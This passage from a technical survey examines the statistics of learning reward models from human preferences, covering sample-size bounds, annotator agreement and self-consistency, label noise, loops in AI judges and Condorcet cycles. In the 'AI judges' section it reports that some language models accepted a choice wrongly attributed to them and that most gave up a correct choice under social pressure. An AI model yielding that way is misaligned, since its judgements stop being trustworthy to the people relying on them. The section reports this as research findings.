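| 10 responses, 900 labels | Any pair, full design | 0.01 | 0.20 |
| | Neighbors in the chain | 0.01 | 0.20 |
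| | Ends of the chain | 0.09 | 0.60 |
| 100 responses, 49,500 labels | Any pair, full design | 0.002 | 0.09 |
| | Neighbors in the chain | 0.002 | 0.09 |
| | Ends of the chain | 0.198 | 0.89 |

The chain is as accurate as the full design for neighbors, but its error between the ends of the longer chain is ten times the full design's. Matching the full design there would take 99 times as many labels.

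The second part of the bound depends on the spectral gap λ₂, which measures how well connected the whole graph is. It is small when few comparisons connect two large groups. The theorem requires λ₂ to grow faster than (log n)², which is 21 for 100 responses. In the table, λ₂ is 1,000 for the full design and about 0.5 for the chain, so the theorem gives no useful guarantee for the chain. This limitation comes from the proof rather than the estimate, since the errors of separate links can be added up.

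Earlier results often required every response to appear in a similar number of comparisons. Han and colleagues drop that condition. If annotators compare randomly chosen pairs, some pairs can be far more likely to be chosen than others, provided that n times the smallest probability grows faster than (log n)². In a well-connected graph with at most one label per pair, the resistance between two responses is roughly 1/a + 1/b, where a and b are the numbers of comparisons that include each response. For example, the resistance between a response in 20 comparisons and one in 80 is about 0.06, which gives a standard error of 0.5.

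Most preference datasets instead have two responses and one label per prompt. The circuit is then a collection of separate one-ohm resistors, and adding prompts doesn't lower any of their resistances. Recovering the reward therefore depends entirely on features that prompts share.

### More values need more data

Shared features help less when a model has to learn many unrelated things from the data. Im and Li (2024), in *On the Generalization of Preference Learning with DPO*, study a model that learns K values at once from one-word answers. Each value has one cluster of statements that match it and another of statements that don't, with Q training examples in each cluster. In the model's hidden states, different values lie at right angles, apart from a component that all statements share.

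An example affects the reward gap of another example only if their answers overlap and their hidden states are similar. Examples of different values therefore barely help each other. Each value gets about 1/K of every training step, so the training time needed grows in proportion to K. Im and Li analyse training only until the implicit reward leads are between about 0.03 and 1.10, well before the model becomes confident. At that point, if the clusters are tight enough, the share of new examples that the model ranks wrongly is, with high probability, at most

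2KQ² e^(−Q^(1/4)/6)

This simplified bound is very loose. Even for one value, it falls below 100% only when Q exceeds about 5.6 billion. It is more informative about how the data requirement grows with the number of values. Doubling the number of values from that point raises the examples needed per cluster by only about 8%, so the total slightly more than doubles. A later version, *Can DPO Learn Diverse Human Values?* (2025), presents the theory as a scaling law.

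Im and Li trained all of Llama-2-7B's weights on between 1 and 16 personas. With more personas, reward gaps grew more slowly over the same number of steps, on both training and new statements. This supports the predicted slowdown but doesn't test the formula for Q. The theory also covers a narrow kind of diversity. Every example in a cluster has the same preferred answer, so the theory estimates the effect of adding more subjects, not the effect of people disagreeing about them.

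### Faster learning from noise-free labels

Some quantities become much easier to learn if annotators never make mistakes. *Learning Parametric Distributions from Samples and Preferences* (Jourdan, Yüce and Flammarion, 2025) studies a learner that sees pairs of random samples, each with a label for the more probable one under the unknown distribution. For a bell curve with a known spread, the more probable sample is the one closer to the unknown mean, so each label shows which side of the pair's midpoint the mean is on.

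After N labels, the mean must lie between the nearest midpoint below it and the nearest midpoint above it. The width of this interval shrinks in proportion to 1/N. For a standard bell curve, it is about 0.035 after 100 pairs and 0.00035 after 10,000. Averaging the samples and ignoring the labels gives standard errors of 0.071 and 0.0071. A hundred times more data therefore shrinks the interval a hundredfold, but the standard error only tenfold. Jourdan and colleagues prove that 1/N is the best possible rate, up to constants that depend on the problem.

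The faster rate requires the true parameter to separate the data, meaning that it agrees with every label. A single wrong label can rule out the true mean or leave no mean consistent with all the labels. With Bradley-Terry noise, labels near the boundary are close to coin tosses, and the rate returns to 1/√N. The faster rate also requires the learner to treat the labels as strict constraints. Adding the usual logistic loss to the fit improves accuracy in the bell-curve case but keeps the slower rate.

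Even so, noise-free labels cannot recover the scale of the rewards, which only contradictory labels reveal.

### Which classes of preferences are learnable?

Economists have studied the more general question of when an observer can learn a person's preferences from their choices at all. Beigman and Vohra studied it in 2006 for consumers who buy goods at given prices. Basu and Echenique (2020), in *On the falsifiability and learnability of decision theories*, study choices between two options, which are closer to preference data.

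The answer depends on the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension of the class of preferences. This is the largest number of pairs, chosen as favorably as possible, for which the class can fit every possible set of labels. A linear reward with k features has dimension k, in line with the counting theorem for separable labels. If the dimension is finite, a large enough sample guarantees accurate predictions on new pairs drawn in the same way. Basu and Echenique calculate it for theories of how people choose between bets whose payoffs depend on an uncertain state of the world:

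| Theory | How a person values a bet | Dimension |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | Average payoff under one set of probabilities | Grows in proportion to the number of states |
| Choquet expected utility | Similar, but the probabilities need not add up | Grows exponentially |
| Max-min expected utility, three or more states | Worst average payoff over several sets of probabilities | Infinite |

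With 10 states, testing expected utility takes 11 choices, while testing the Choquet theory takes more than 250. With 20 states, testing the Choquet theory takes more than 180,000 choices.

The class of all consistent rankings also has infinite dimension. The proof uses pairs that have no item in common, so any set of labels fits some ranking. The same holds when scores are unconstrained and each prompt has only one comparison.

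If the class of preferences has infinite dimension, no single sample size works for every preference in the class and every way of choosing pairs. Even so, *Recovering Preferences from Finite Data* (2019) shows that, under conditions on the class and on how the pairs arise, the preference that contradicts the fewest labels approaches the true one as the number of pairs grows. If the dimension is finite, there is also a guaranteed rate of convergence.

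### Learning without a true reward in the class

An agnostic guarantee ensures only that the learned reward will predict nearly as well as the best reward in the class, without assuming that a true reward exists.

Suppose we have 1,000 candidate reward functions, draw N labelled pairs independently, and choose the candidate that contradicts the fewest labels. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that at least one candidate's error rate in the sample differs from its true error rate by more than ε is at most 2,000 × e^(−2Nε²). With 53,000 labels and ε = 1%, this chance is at most 5%. So with at least 95% probability, the chosen candidate's true error rate is within two percentage points of the best candidate's, because the chosen candidate can look at most one point better than it is and the best candidate at most one point worse.

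A million candidates would need only about 88,000 labels, because the number depends on the logarithm of the class size. For infinite classes, the VC dimension V takes the place of that logarithm:

error of the learned reward ≤ error of the best in the class + C √((V + log(1/δ)) / N)

Assuming that some candidate is perfect greatly reduces the number of labels needed. If one of the 1,000 candidates agrees with every label that the population could give, about 500 labels are enough to find a candidate with an error rate below 2%, because one with a higher error rate is unlikely to match all 500.

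The agnostic guarantee has three weaknesses for reward models. The best reward in the class may still be bad, and the guarantee doesn't cover what that reward represents. The guarantee also assumes that new pairs come from the same source as the training pairs, which stops being true once a language model trains against the reward. Finally, a network that can fit any labels on a million pairs has, by definition, a dimension of at least a million, so the formula gives no useful guarantee at that dataset size. If such a network predicts new labels well, something else must explain it, such as the network's starting features or the training method.

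### Testing the alignment trilemma

Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, claim that no system trained on human feedback can represent diverse values, resist attacks and changes in conditions, and be practical to train, all at the same time. They call this the alignment trilemma. They state that the number of operations needed to meet strict targets for the first two grows exponentially with the complexity of the context, and that representing the world's population takes 10 to 100 million samples.

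The paper calls a model representative if the average value that people place on it is within ε of the value estimated from the learned reward. This is much weaker than the usual meaning of the word. A model that everyone hates would qualify if the estimate was accurate, and so would one that 60% of people love and 40% hate. Ratings from 0 to 1 by about 38,000 randomly chosen people would estimate the average to within 0.01 with 99.9% confidence, whatever the size of the population. Estimating a separate average for each of 1,000 groups would take about 73 million ratings, which is in the range that the paper gives, but that number grows roughly in proportion to the number of groups, not exponentially.

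The definition of robustness has a similar problem. It requires the average value to stay acceptable with probability at least 1 − δ when a disturbance is drawn at random. If a model passes 3,000 random tests without a failure, we can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below 0.1%. Building a model that passes may be difficult, but the definition doesn't imply that the difficulty grows exponentially. The argument for intractability uses a stronger requirement, good performance under the worst possible disturbance, which is NP-hard to find in general. That doesn't show that the disturbances a real system faces are hard to handle.

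The paper states its exponential lower bound without a proof. The formula also divides by n, and if n means the size of the population, as it does elsewhere in the paper, the bound would fall as the population grew. The paper's figure of 1,000 to 10,000 comparisons for current practice is also doubtful, since InstructGPT had already used comparisons on 33,000 prompts. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that their worst-case reasoning may overstate the costs and that they have no empirical validation. The tension they describe may well be real, since covering more groups takes more labels and gives attackers more places to insert bad ones. But the trilemma is still a conjecture about learning from preferences, and it concerns stronger goals than the ones the paper defines.

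## How consistent are the labels people actually give?

The sample-size guarantees assume that annotators' choices follow fixed probabilities that a learner can estimate. Testing this assumption requires data from real annotators, and "consistency" can refer to four measurements, each of which needs a different kind of data.

| Measurement | What the dataset must contain |
|---|---|
| Agreement between annotators | Labels from at least two people on the same pair |
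| Self-agreement | The same pair, shown to the same person at least twice |
| Stability under rewording or reordering | The same pair in a different wording or order |
| Freedom from loops | Three or more responses to one prompt, with every pair among them compared |

People can be consistent in their own answers and still often disagree with each other. Suppose 84% of people prefer response A to B and never change their minds. Two random people then agree 73% of the time, while each person always gives the same answer. If instead everyone chooses at random each time, with an 84% chance of picking A, two people still agree 73% of the time, but each person also repeats their own earlier answer only 73% of the time. To distinguish these cases, researchers have to ask the same people the same question more than once.

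A dataset with only one labeled pair per prompt can't directly show any of the four, because no pair has a second label and no prompt has a third response. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) note in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that the most widely used preference datasets lack the repeated items these tests need. Lambert says in *Lecture 8* that very few open models come with fully open human preference data and an account of how it was collected.

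Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, had 50 people relabel comparisons from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dataset of responses compared for helpfulness and harmlessness. Their choices matched the existing labels 56.1% of the time. The researchers who built the dataset agreed with its annotators 63% of the time.

### Agreement between annotators

Recent studies mostly find that people choosing between two responses agree 70% to 80% of the time. Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, asked experts with at least a master's degree to compare long research reports written by AI systems. Three experts labelled each of 5,651 pairs. Any two of them agreed 71.4% of the time, and all three agreed on 57.8% of the pairs. Agreement was higher on law and science than on the arts and daily life. The researchers made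 the comparisons hard by keeping only the two best reports for each question. *TaP* (2025) checked 300 prompts and found human agreement of nearly 80%.

Agreement is lower when annotators have more options. In *SocialArena* (2026), a test of social intelligence in language models, three annotators chose among four labels. All three agreed on 39% of items, two agreed on 53%, and all three differed on 8%, so a random pair of annotators agreed 57% of the time. Uniform guessing would give 25%, but chance agreement is higher when annotators favour the same label. If they ignored the responses, chose that label 60% of the time and split the rest evenly among the other three, they would agree 41% of the time. *Counting on Consensus* (2026), a guide to agreement statistics, recommends accounting for how common each label is and reporting confidence intervals. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic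 Conversational Contexts* (2026), five people labelled each turn of a conversation, and all five agreed on only about a quarter of the turns.

The early RLHF papers reported similar rates. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), researchers agreed with their hired labelers 38% of the time on sentiment and 46% on summaries, compared with 25% expected from random guessing. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), labelers agreed with each other 72% of the time on the training data and with researchers about 65% to 85% of the time, depending on the labeler and the difficulty of the comparison. Researchers agreed among themselves 73% of the time. *Methodological reflections for AI alignment research using human feedback* (2023) notes that the reported rate rose to 95% after discussion, though discussion can lead people to conform as well as correct mistakes.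 The InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), reported 72.6% agreement among the labelers who produced its training data and 77.3% among a separate group.

Agreement also varies with what people are judging. *RMB* (2024) found 70% agreement on helpfulness and 86% on harmlessness. In *HREF* (2024), human agreement averaged 67% and ranged from about 60% to 74% across 11 kinds of task.

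### What agreement implies about accuracy

Lv and colleagues' 71.4% agreement rate is the lowest possible value for the upper bound on the accuracy of any model trained on their labels. They treat it as the practical upper bound itself.

Let m be the share of people who prefer the more popular response in a pair. Two random annotators agree with probability m² + (1 − m)². A model that always predicts the popular response matches a random annotator with probability m, and no model can do better without knowing who the annotator is. If a is the agreement on the pair, then

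m = (1 + √(2a − 1)) / 2

Suppose average agreement is 73%. If disagreement is spread evenly, 84% of people choose the majority label on every pair (m = 0.84), and the best possible accuracy is 84%. Average agreement would also be 73% if people were unanimous on 46% of pairs and evenly split on the other 54%. A model could then be right on all of the unanimous pairs but only half of the split ones, so its accuracy could be at most 46% + 27% = 73%. For any other pattern with the same average agreement, the best possible accuracy is between 73% and 84%, because m is a concave function of a, the agreement rate on a pair.

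The ceiling can be higher if the model has to predict the majority vote of three annotators, since voting removes some of the noise:

| Agreement between two annotators | Best accuracy on one label | Best accuracy on a majority of three |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60–72% | 60–81% |
| 73% | 73–84% | 73–93% |
| 80% | 80–89% | 80–96% |
| 90% | 90–95% | 90–99% |

Lv and colleagues test their models against majority votes, so the highest achievable accuracy could be anywhere from 71% to 92%. Their best model scored 65.7%, which could be about 6 points below that ceiling or about 26. They conclude that most of the remaining error comes from ambiguous pairs, but the agreement rate alone can't establish that because it leaves the size of the gap so uncertain.

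Three labels per pair can't show whether disagreement is spread evenly across pairs or concentrated in some of them either. With two options, the expected share of pairs on which all three annotators agree depends only on average agreement. At 73% agreement, that share is 59.5% in both cases. Five labels would help, because all five annotators would agree on 42% of pairs if disagreement were spread evenly and 49% if it were concentrated.

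*Learning to summarize from human feedback* reports that, where enough labelers had judged the same pairs, taking the majority vote of three raised agreement with researchers from 72% to 77%. Agreement should have risen to 78% if disagreement was spread evenly across the pairs, and not at all if it was concentrated in some of them. Disagreement therefore seems to have been fairly evenly spread, which would put the ceiling for a single label at roughly 80% to 83%. This estimate assumes that the researchers' judgements varied in the same way as the labelers', and it ignores sampling error.

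The same arithmetic explains how a language model can agree with people more often than people agree with each other. In *TaP*, the highest agreement between human and AI annotators was 90.3%, against nearly 80% among humans. An AI judge that always picks the response most people prefer could reach 89% if people disagreed equally often on every prompt. The remaining difference of about one point isn't surprising, because 90.3% is the best of several results on only 300 prompts.

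Ceilings also help in interpreting how well reward models fit their training data. *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) examined an open reward model trained on HH-RLHF's 160,800 pairs and other data. The model scored the rejected response higher on 26% of the HH-RLHF pairs, so it matched 74% of the labels. If 63% is the right agreement rate for this dataset, no reward function could match more than about 75% of new labels, so 74% is close to the limit set by human disagreement.

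Revel and colleagues also had GPT-4 Turbo judge the pairs. It agreed with the human label on 86% of the pairs that the reward model ranked correctly both before and after training on HH-RLHF, but on only 34% of the pairs that the reward model ranked incorrectly both times. Many of the human labels in the second group may be mistakes or close calls, although the two models could also share a bias.

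### The same person, asked again

The best evidence on repeated choices comes from moral dilemmas, not from comparisons of model responses. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024), Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues asked people which of two fictional patients should receive the only available kidney. The larger of their two studies had 82 participants and up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six pairs appeared twice in every session, with the patients and their characteristics listed in varying order.

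Stability was the share of times a person made their more common choice. It was at least 99% on three pairs chosen to be uncontroversial and 86% to 88% on three controversial ones. Someone tossing a coin would average about 59% over 20 presentations, because one side usually comes up more often than the other.

Allowing for variation between participants, a stability of 86% means that two answers from the same person match about 80% of the time. On one of the controversial pairs, the answers split 53% to 47%, so answers from two different people would match about half the time. More than half of the disagreement on that pair therefore came from differences between people that lasted the two weeks, and the rest came from people changing their answers.

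In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment with 404 people who each completed at least three sessions. On average, participants changed their answers 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the comparison, and more often when they found the comparison difficult. Boerstler and colleagues cite a similar range, 8% to 20%, for dilemmas about sacrificing some people to save others.

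Keswani and colleagues also trained a Bradley-Terry model with a neural scoring function on each person's choices. Its error rate was 16 percentage points higher for people whose answers and decision rules both changed a lot than for people whose answers and rules both stayed stable. Some of this gap is unavoidable, because no model can reliably predict an answer the person hasn't settled on.

We can't tell from the choices why people changed. Some participants relied more and more on the characteristic they considered most important, which could mean that they were tired or that they had worked out what they thought. In interviews for *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), two participants were asked for their reasons and changed their minds about whether a patient's dependents should matter. It is unclear how far these rates apply to ordinary comparisons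 of chatbot replies, where less is at stake but annotators may also care less.

### Non-attitudes and constructed preferences

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that developers should check whether a response reflects a preference at all before deciding how to combine it with others. They draw on two findings from the behavioral sciences. Philip Converse reported in 1964 that many people gave nearly random answers when surveys repeated the same political questions months later. Researchers call such answers *non-attitudes*, because the person has no opinion for the question to measure. Paul Slovic and others found that people often build a preference on the spot from whatever considerations come to mind, which makes it a *constructed preference*. Adding errors in the measurement itself gives four types of response:

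| Type | Reply that one person scored more than once | Scores out of 100 | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | A standard greeting in answer to "Hello" | 10, 50, 100 | Exclude it or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference | A neutral answer on whether Kanye West is a good role model | 87, 54 | Ask the question better |
| Measurement artifact | A reply that only repeats the prompt | 47, 1 | Fix the task or screen annotators |
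| Genuine preference, here an unsettled one | Agreement that someone who leads an insurrection can't be good | 63, 85 | Use it for training |

Ghafouri and colleagues studied PRISM, a dataset in which people score the responses of many language models. They found 683 cases where one person had scored two nearly identical exchanges. In 136 of them, or 20%, the scores differed by at least 15 points. But the responses were identical in only 65 of the 136, so some of the score gaps in the other 71 may reflect real differences in the text. They also report that the median annotator was inconsistent on 56% of similar pairs. That figure seems to come from a much larger pool, in which the prompts were similar but the responses could be quite different.

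Ghafouri and colleagues classified the 44 inconsistent cases in which the prompt, response and model were the same. They counted 25 non-attitudes, 14 constructed preferences, 4 measurement artifacts and 1 genuine preference. These numbers don't measure how common non-attitudes are among all labels, since the sample contains only inconsistent ones. The counts also depend on what people happened to score twice. Eighteen of the 44 exchanges were greetings, thanks or similar, and the researchers classified them all as non-attitudes because they could see no plausible basis for a preference.

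A person's comparisons can stay consistent even when their scores change. For example, someone could give the same greeting 50 one day and 100 the next, yet always prefer it to a rude one.

Ghafouri and colleagues studied the effect of rewording prompts using *PluriHarms* (2026), in which 100 people rated the harmfulness of 150 prompts from 0 to 100. The researchers judged three pairs of prompts to be equivalent requests in different words. In 16.7% of cases, a person's two ratings for a pair differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's boron controls and 0 to a request for a plan to do much the same thing.

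The average ratings suggest that wording was not the only cause. The reactor prompts averaged 80 and 65, so the wording did seem to matter there. Two requests about finding weaknesses in software had almost the same average, 48 and 49, yet 22% of people rated them more than 30 points apart. Either people rated inconsistently, or the wording raised some people's ratings and lowered others'. PluriHarms contains no exact repeats, so we can't tell how much ratings would have varied without any rewording.

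### Removing the inconsistent annotators

Ghafouri and colleagues then tested whether inconsistency affects the combined judgements. They sorted the PluriHarms prompts into themes, such as self-harm and privacy, and defined an inconsistency ratio for each person and theme:

variance of the person's ratings within the theme / average variance of equally large random sets of that person's ratings

A ratio near 1 means the person's ratings vary as much within the theme as across unrelated prompts. A ratio well below 1 means the person gives similar ratings across the theme, which the paper treats as a sign of stable preferences.

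The more consistent half of annotators gave harm ratings that were 13.2 points higher on average than the other half's. The correlation between inconsistency and average harm rating was −0.65. The paper's main result is that filtering out inconsistent annotators shifts mean ratings by 13.2 points and changes whether the majority judges a prompt harmful for 18.6% of prompts.

The 13.2-point and 18.6% figures both overstate the effect of the filter. The 13.2 points are the gap between the consistent and inconsistent halves, so dropping one half would move the overall average by about 6.6 points. For the majority verdicts, Ghafouri and colleagues repeatedly drew five annotators and checked whether most of them rated the prompt above 50. Using only the consistent half changed the verdict on 17 of the 150 prompts (11%), and using only the inconsistent half changed it on 11 prompts. The 18.6% appears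 to be the sum of the two, 28 out of 150.

A more basic objection is that the filter changes whose opinions count. Consistent annotators rate content as more harmful, so removing inconsistent ones removes many of the more permissive people. Ghafouri and colleagues interpret the correlation as a sign that unstable judgements are biased towards permissiveness, but permissive people may steadily hold a different view.

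The inconsistency ratio can't rule this out, because it compares ratings of different prompts, not repeated ratings of the same one. Suppose a theme contains five prompts of increasing severity. A strict person rates them 90, 95, 100, 100 and 100, and a permissive person rates them 10, 30, 50, 80 and 100. If random sets of either person's ratings have a variance of 1,500, the strict person's ratio is 0.01 and the permissive person's is 0.71. Each might repeat their own ratings exactly the next day. The permissive person looks less consistent only because they distinguish more between mild and severe prompts.

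Demographic and psychological traits barely predicted the ratio, so the filter doesn't simply remove one demographic group. But annotators did disagree in systematic ways, and *PluriHarms* reports that education and past experience of toxic content, together with the content of the prompt, helped explain differences in harm ratings. A fairer test would compare consistent and inconsistent annotators who are equally strict on average, with consistency measured on exact repeats.

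Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that it is still unknown whether filtering produces a better reward model. An earlier paper, *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, reports that leaving out the workers with the lowest agreement rates did not help.

Measuring self-agreement directly would be cheap. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5% to 8% of each annotator's items, with at least 15 to 20 repeats per person and at least 20 other items between an item and its repeat. In their example, this adds $250 to a $5,000 budget. With 20 repeats, the estimate of a true 80% self-agreement rate has a standard error of 9 percentage points, which is precise enough to catch most people who answer at random but not to rank careful annotators.

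### Unnoticed swaps and flipped labels

Wu tested how firmly people hold their choices by secretly changing them. After a participant picked a response, Wu sometimes showed the other one on the next page as the participant's choice and asked for a justification. Participants missed 91% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 noticed none.

The experiment shows that a fluent justification is weak evidence that a label reflects a firm preference. It doesn't show that 91% of preference labels are wrong, since the participants had already made their choices when the swap happened. They had just read two unfamiliar texts and could no longer see them side by side, so some may have forgotten which was which. Some of the justifications fitted the original choice better than the swapped one.

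Wu also trained reward models on HH-RLHF after reversing some of the labels at random. A model with 86 million parameters stayed above 61% accuracy with up to 30% of labels reversed, but its average reward gap halved when 16% were reversed. The gap for a model with 2 billion parameters halved at 33%.

The Bradley-Terry model predicts this pattern. If 75% of labels favor A, reversing 23% of them at random halves A's reward lead from 1.10 to 0.55, but A stays ahead until half the labels are reversed. Accuracy on held-out pairs can therefore stay high while the reward gaps, which determine how strongly the language model changes, shrink considerably.

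Errors spread randomly across pairs may do less damage than errors concentrated on the close ones. When Wu reversed the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest reward gaps, the signal almost disappeared. The kidney studies found that people also waver most on difficult choices, but wavering would make those labels more like coin tosses, which should do less damage than reversing them all.

### Loops and tests of the Bradley-Terry model

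There is little evidence on how often one person's comparisons of model responses form loops. Lambert notes that preferences can be intransitive when the choice is complex, but gives no rate. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) cites earlier evidence of intransitive human preferences and mentions that no curated dataset of them exists.

Even if researchers collected the data, a few loops would not show that anyone has cyclic preferences, because random errors can also produce them. Suppose a person ranks A above B and B above C, but independently gives the wrong answer to each comparison with probability ε. The three answers form a loop with probability ε(1 − ε). Two answers to the same comparison differ with twice that probability, 2ε(1 − ε). So if people change 20% of their answers on repeated pairs, as they did on controversial kidney choices, random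 errors alone should produce loops in about 10% of triples. If the same person repeated the loop in the same direction when asked again, that would be evidence of a real cycle. Loops can also appear when researchers pool labels from people who are each consistent.

Testing the Bradley-Terry model takes even more data, because the model predicts probabilities as well as an order. If 75% of people prefer A to B and 75% prefer B to C, the odds are 3 to 1 for each pair. The model multiplies them to get 9 to 1, so it predicts that 90% prefer A to C. If the true figure were 75%, an experiment with 100 labels on each of the three pairs would detect the discrepancy about four times in five. Three or five labels per pair are far too few to test a single prompt, although researchers could pool many prompts. Reward model accuracy can't replace this test, because a reward model can predict most choices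 correctly and still get their probabilities wrong.

### AI judges

Loops are better documented for AI judges because having a model make every comparison is cheap. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found loops in GPT-4 Turbo's judgments in all four scenarios it tested. They were generally more common when the models being compared were closer in quality. GPT-3.5 Turbo, a weaker judge, had more loops in every scenario. *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (2026), which measures loops separately for each document, notes that they are expected when the alternatives are nearly equal.

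Changing the instructions doesn't seem to help much. According to *ELSPR* (2025), earlier work tried six prompt templates with limited success. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* found that judges were more accurate but produced more loops when asked to reason before comparing two responses. Methods that scored responses instead of comparing them directly produced almost none.

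Part of the problem is that GPT-4o, in the same experiments, tended to favor whichever response came first. A judge that always chose the first response would produce loops in a quarter of triples if the responses were shown in random order, the same rate as a coin toss. But a judge can avoid loops and still be bad, for example by always preferring the longer response. Agreement between judges, which exceeded 90% in *TaP*, doesn't show that they are good either, since several models can share the same bias.

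AI judges are most reliable on cases where people agree with each other. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts*, a judge giving yes-or-no verdicts was 93% accurate when all five people agreed, and became less accurate as they agreed less.

Wu also ran a version of the swap experiment on 15 language models by telling each one that it had chosen the response it had rejected. Nine almost always corrected the error, while the other six accepted it between 4% and 33% of the time. Some models needed to see their earlier reasoning to catch the error. DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7% when it had given only a choice without reasoning. Under explicit social pressure, the median model gave up its choice 91% of the time, even when Wu described that choice correctly. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may be more consistent.

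## Can consistent people produce data that no reward fits?

Majorities can form a loop even when nobody's own preferences do. Suppose three annotators each have a clear ranking of the same three responses:

| Annotator | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

Suppose annotator 1 ranks A over B over C, annotator 2 ranks B over C over A, and annotator 3 ranks C over A over B. Two thirds of them prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A, which is called a Condorcet cycle. No reward function can reproduce these majorities, because it would have to score A above B, B above C, and C above A. Adding annotators doesn't help if the population divides equally among the three rankings. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that the reward learned from such data depends partly on which pairs the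 dataset contains.

The standard theory of choice, as Zeng and colleagues present it, assumes that a single decision maker's preferences are transitive, meaning that someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. This assumption may be roughly right. *Advancing preference testing in humans and animals* cites an analysis of several datasets that found relatively few violations. But in Condorcet's example, the group's preferences are not transitive even though every annotator's are.

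### Two levels of consistency

We can ask a reward function to match a population in two ways. The weaker demand is that it gives the higher number to whichever response the majority prefers, on every pair. The stronger demand is that it reproduces the preference probabilities through the Bradley-Terry model, which is what "rationalizable" means. The log-odds must then add up along chains:

log-odds(A over C) = log-odds(A over B) + log-odds(B over C)

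Suppose 90% of choices favor A over B, 90% favor B over C, and 60% favor A over C. Any reward that ranks A above B above C matches all three majorities. But odds of 9 to 1 on each of the first two pairs imply odds of 81 to 1, or 98.8%, on the third, so no reward function reproduces all three percentages.

These particular numbers could not come from people with fixed rankings. At most 10% of them disagree that A is better than B, and at most 10% disagree that B is better than C. At least 80% therefore accept both, and all of those people must prefer A to C. Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2026), in *Benchmarking Large Language Model Rationality Using Measurement Axioms*, give the general condition, where P(AB) is the probability of choosing A over B:

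P(AB) + P(BC) − P(AC) ≤ 1

For up to five options, some mixture of strict rankings produces the probabilities if and only if this inequality holds for every choice of three options. The mixture can also describe one person whose ranking changes between occasions. *Individuals with ventromedial frontal damage display unstable but transitive preferences* applies the test to individual people, who each chose 15 times between each pair of items.

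Preference data can have loop-free majorities without coming from any mixture of rankings, as in the 90/90/60 case, and a mixture of rankings can still produce a loop, as in Condorcet's example. Condorcet's equal split gives the strongest three-response loop that people with fixed rankings can produce. Each person can agree with at most two of the loop's three steps, so the three majorities can't average more than two thirds.

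Shared standards break such loops quickly. Suppose we replace part of Condorcet's population with people who all rank A above B above C:

| Share with the common ranking | A over B, and B over C | A over C | A over C implied by Bradley-Terry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 67% | 33% | 80% |
| 25% | 75% | 50% | 90% |
| 40% | 80% | 60% | 94% |
| 70% | 90% | 80% | 98.8% |

Once more than a quarter of the population has the common ranking, the loop disappears and a reward can match every majority. But the log-odds still don't add up, even when 70% of people agree completely, so a population of consistent people can meet the weaker demand of matching majorities and still fail the stronger one.

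### Liu and colleagues' theorems

For the weaker demand, Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) prove in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* that if no pair is exactly tied, a reward function can match the majority preference on every pair if and only if there is no Condorcet cycle. The reasoning is the same as for the win graph of a finite dataset, with majorities in place of single labels.

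They also show that checking the responses three at a time is enough, because every longer loop contains a loop of three. Suppose A beats B, B beats C, C beats D and D beats A. If C beats A, then A, B and C form a loop. If A beats C, then A, C and D form one.

Three annotators who rank three responses at random produce a loop 5.6% of the time. Their rankings can combine in 6³ = 216 equally likely ways. A loop requires the three rankings in Condorcet's example, or the same three reversed, and the annotators can hold either set in six ways, so 12 of the 216 combinations produce a loop. Adding annotators raises the chance to only about 8.8% in the limit.

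Adding responses has a much larger effect. Liu and colleagues prove that for three or more annotators ranking at random, the chance of at least one loop among n responses is at least

1 − c₁e^(−c₂n)

where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants. We can see why by dividing the responses into separate groups of three. With three annotators, each group has a 5.6% chance of forming a loop, independently of the others. Thirty responses make ten groups, so the chance of a loop is at least 43%. With 300 responses it is at least 99.7%, and this ignores loops that run between groups.

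Uniformly random rankings are an unrealistic model of taste, so Liu and colleagues extend the theorem to the Luce model, which allows some responses to be better than others. Each response has a positive weight. An annotator picks a favorite with probability proportional to the weights, then picks a second choice from the remaining responses in the same way, and so on. If all the weights lie between two fixed positive limits, the chance of a loop still approaches one exponentially fast as the number of responses grows. The constants now depend on those limits and on the number of annotators.

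### The loops come from small panels

Liu and colleagues conclude that, with high probability, a reward model cannot accurately capture human preferences. Their theorems support a narrower conclusion, because they assume a fixed number of annotators as the number of responses grows.

In the Luce model, a randomly drawn person prefers A to B with probability λ_A/(λ_A + λ_B), where λ is a response's weight. This is the Bradley-Terry formula with a reward of ln λ, so one reward function reproduces the population's preferences exactly. The loops appear only because a small panel is a noisy sample of the population. If rankings are uniformly random, the population splits evenly on every pair, and a constant reward reproduces that split.

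For example, take three responses with weights 9, 3 and 1. The population prefers A to B by 75%, B to C by 75%, and A to C by 90%, as Bradley-Terry requires. Three annotators drawn from this population produce a loop 0.8% of the time. With 101 annotators, the chance is below one in a million. The loop becomes less likely here as the pool of annotators grows, although Dong, Yu and Poupart describe the theorem as a result about a growing pool.

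Small panels are still a realistic worry because few preference datasets have more than a handful of labels per pair. No reward would match the majority of three annotators on every pair among hundreds of responses to one prompt. But matching all those majorities would mean fitting noise in the panel's labels.

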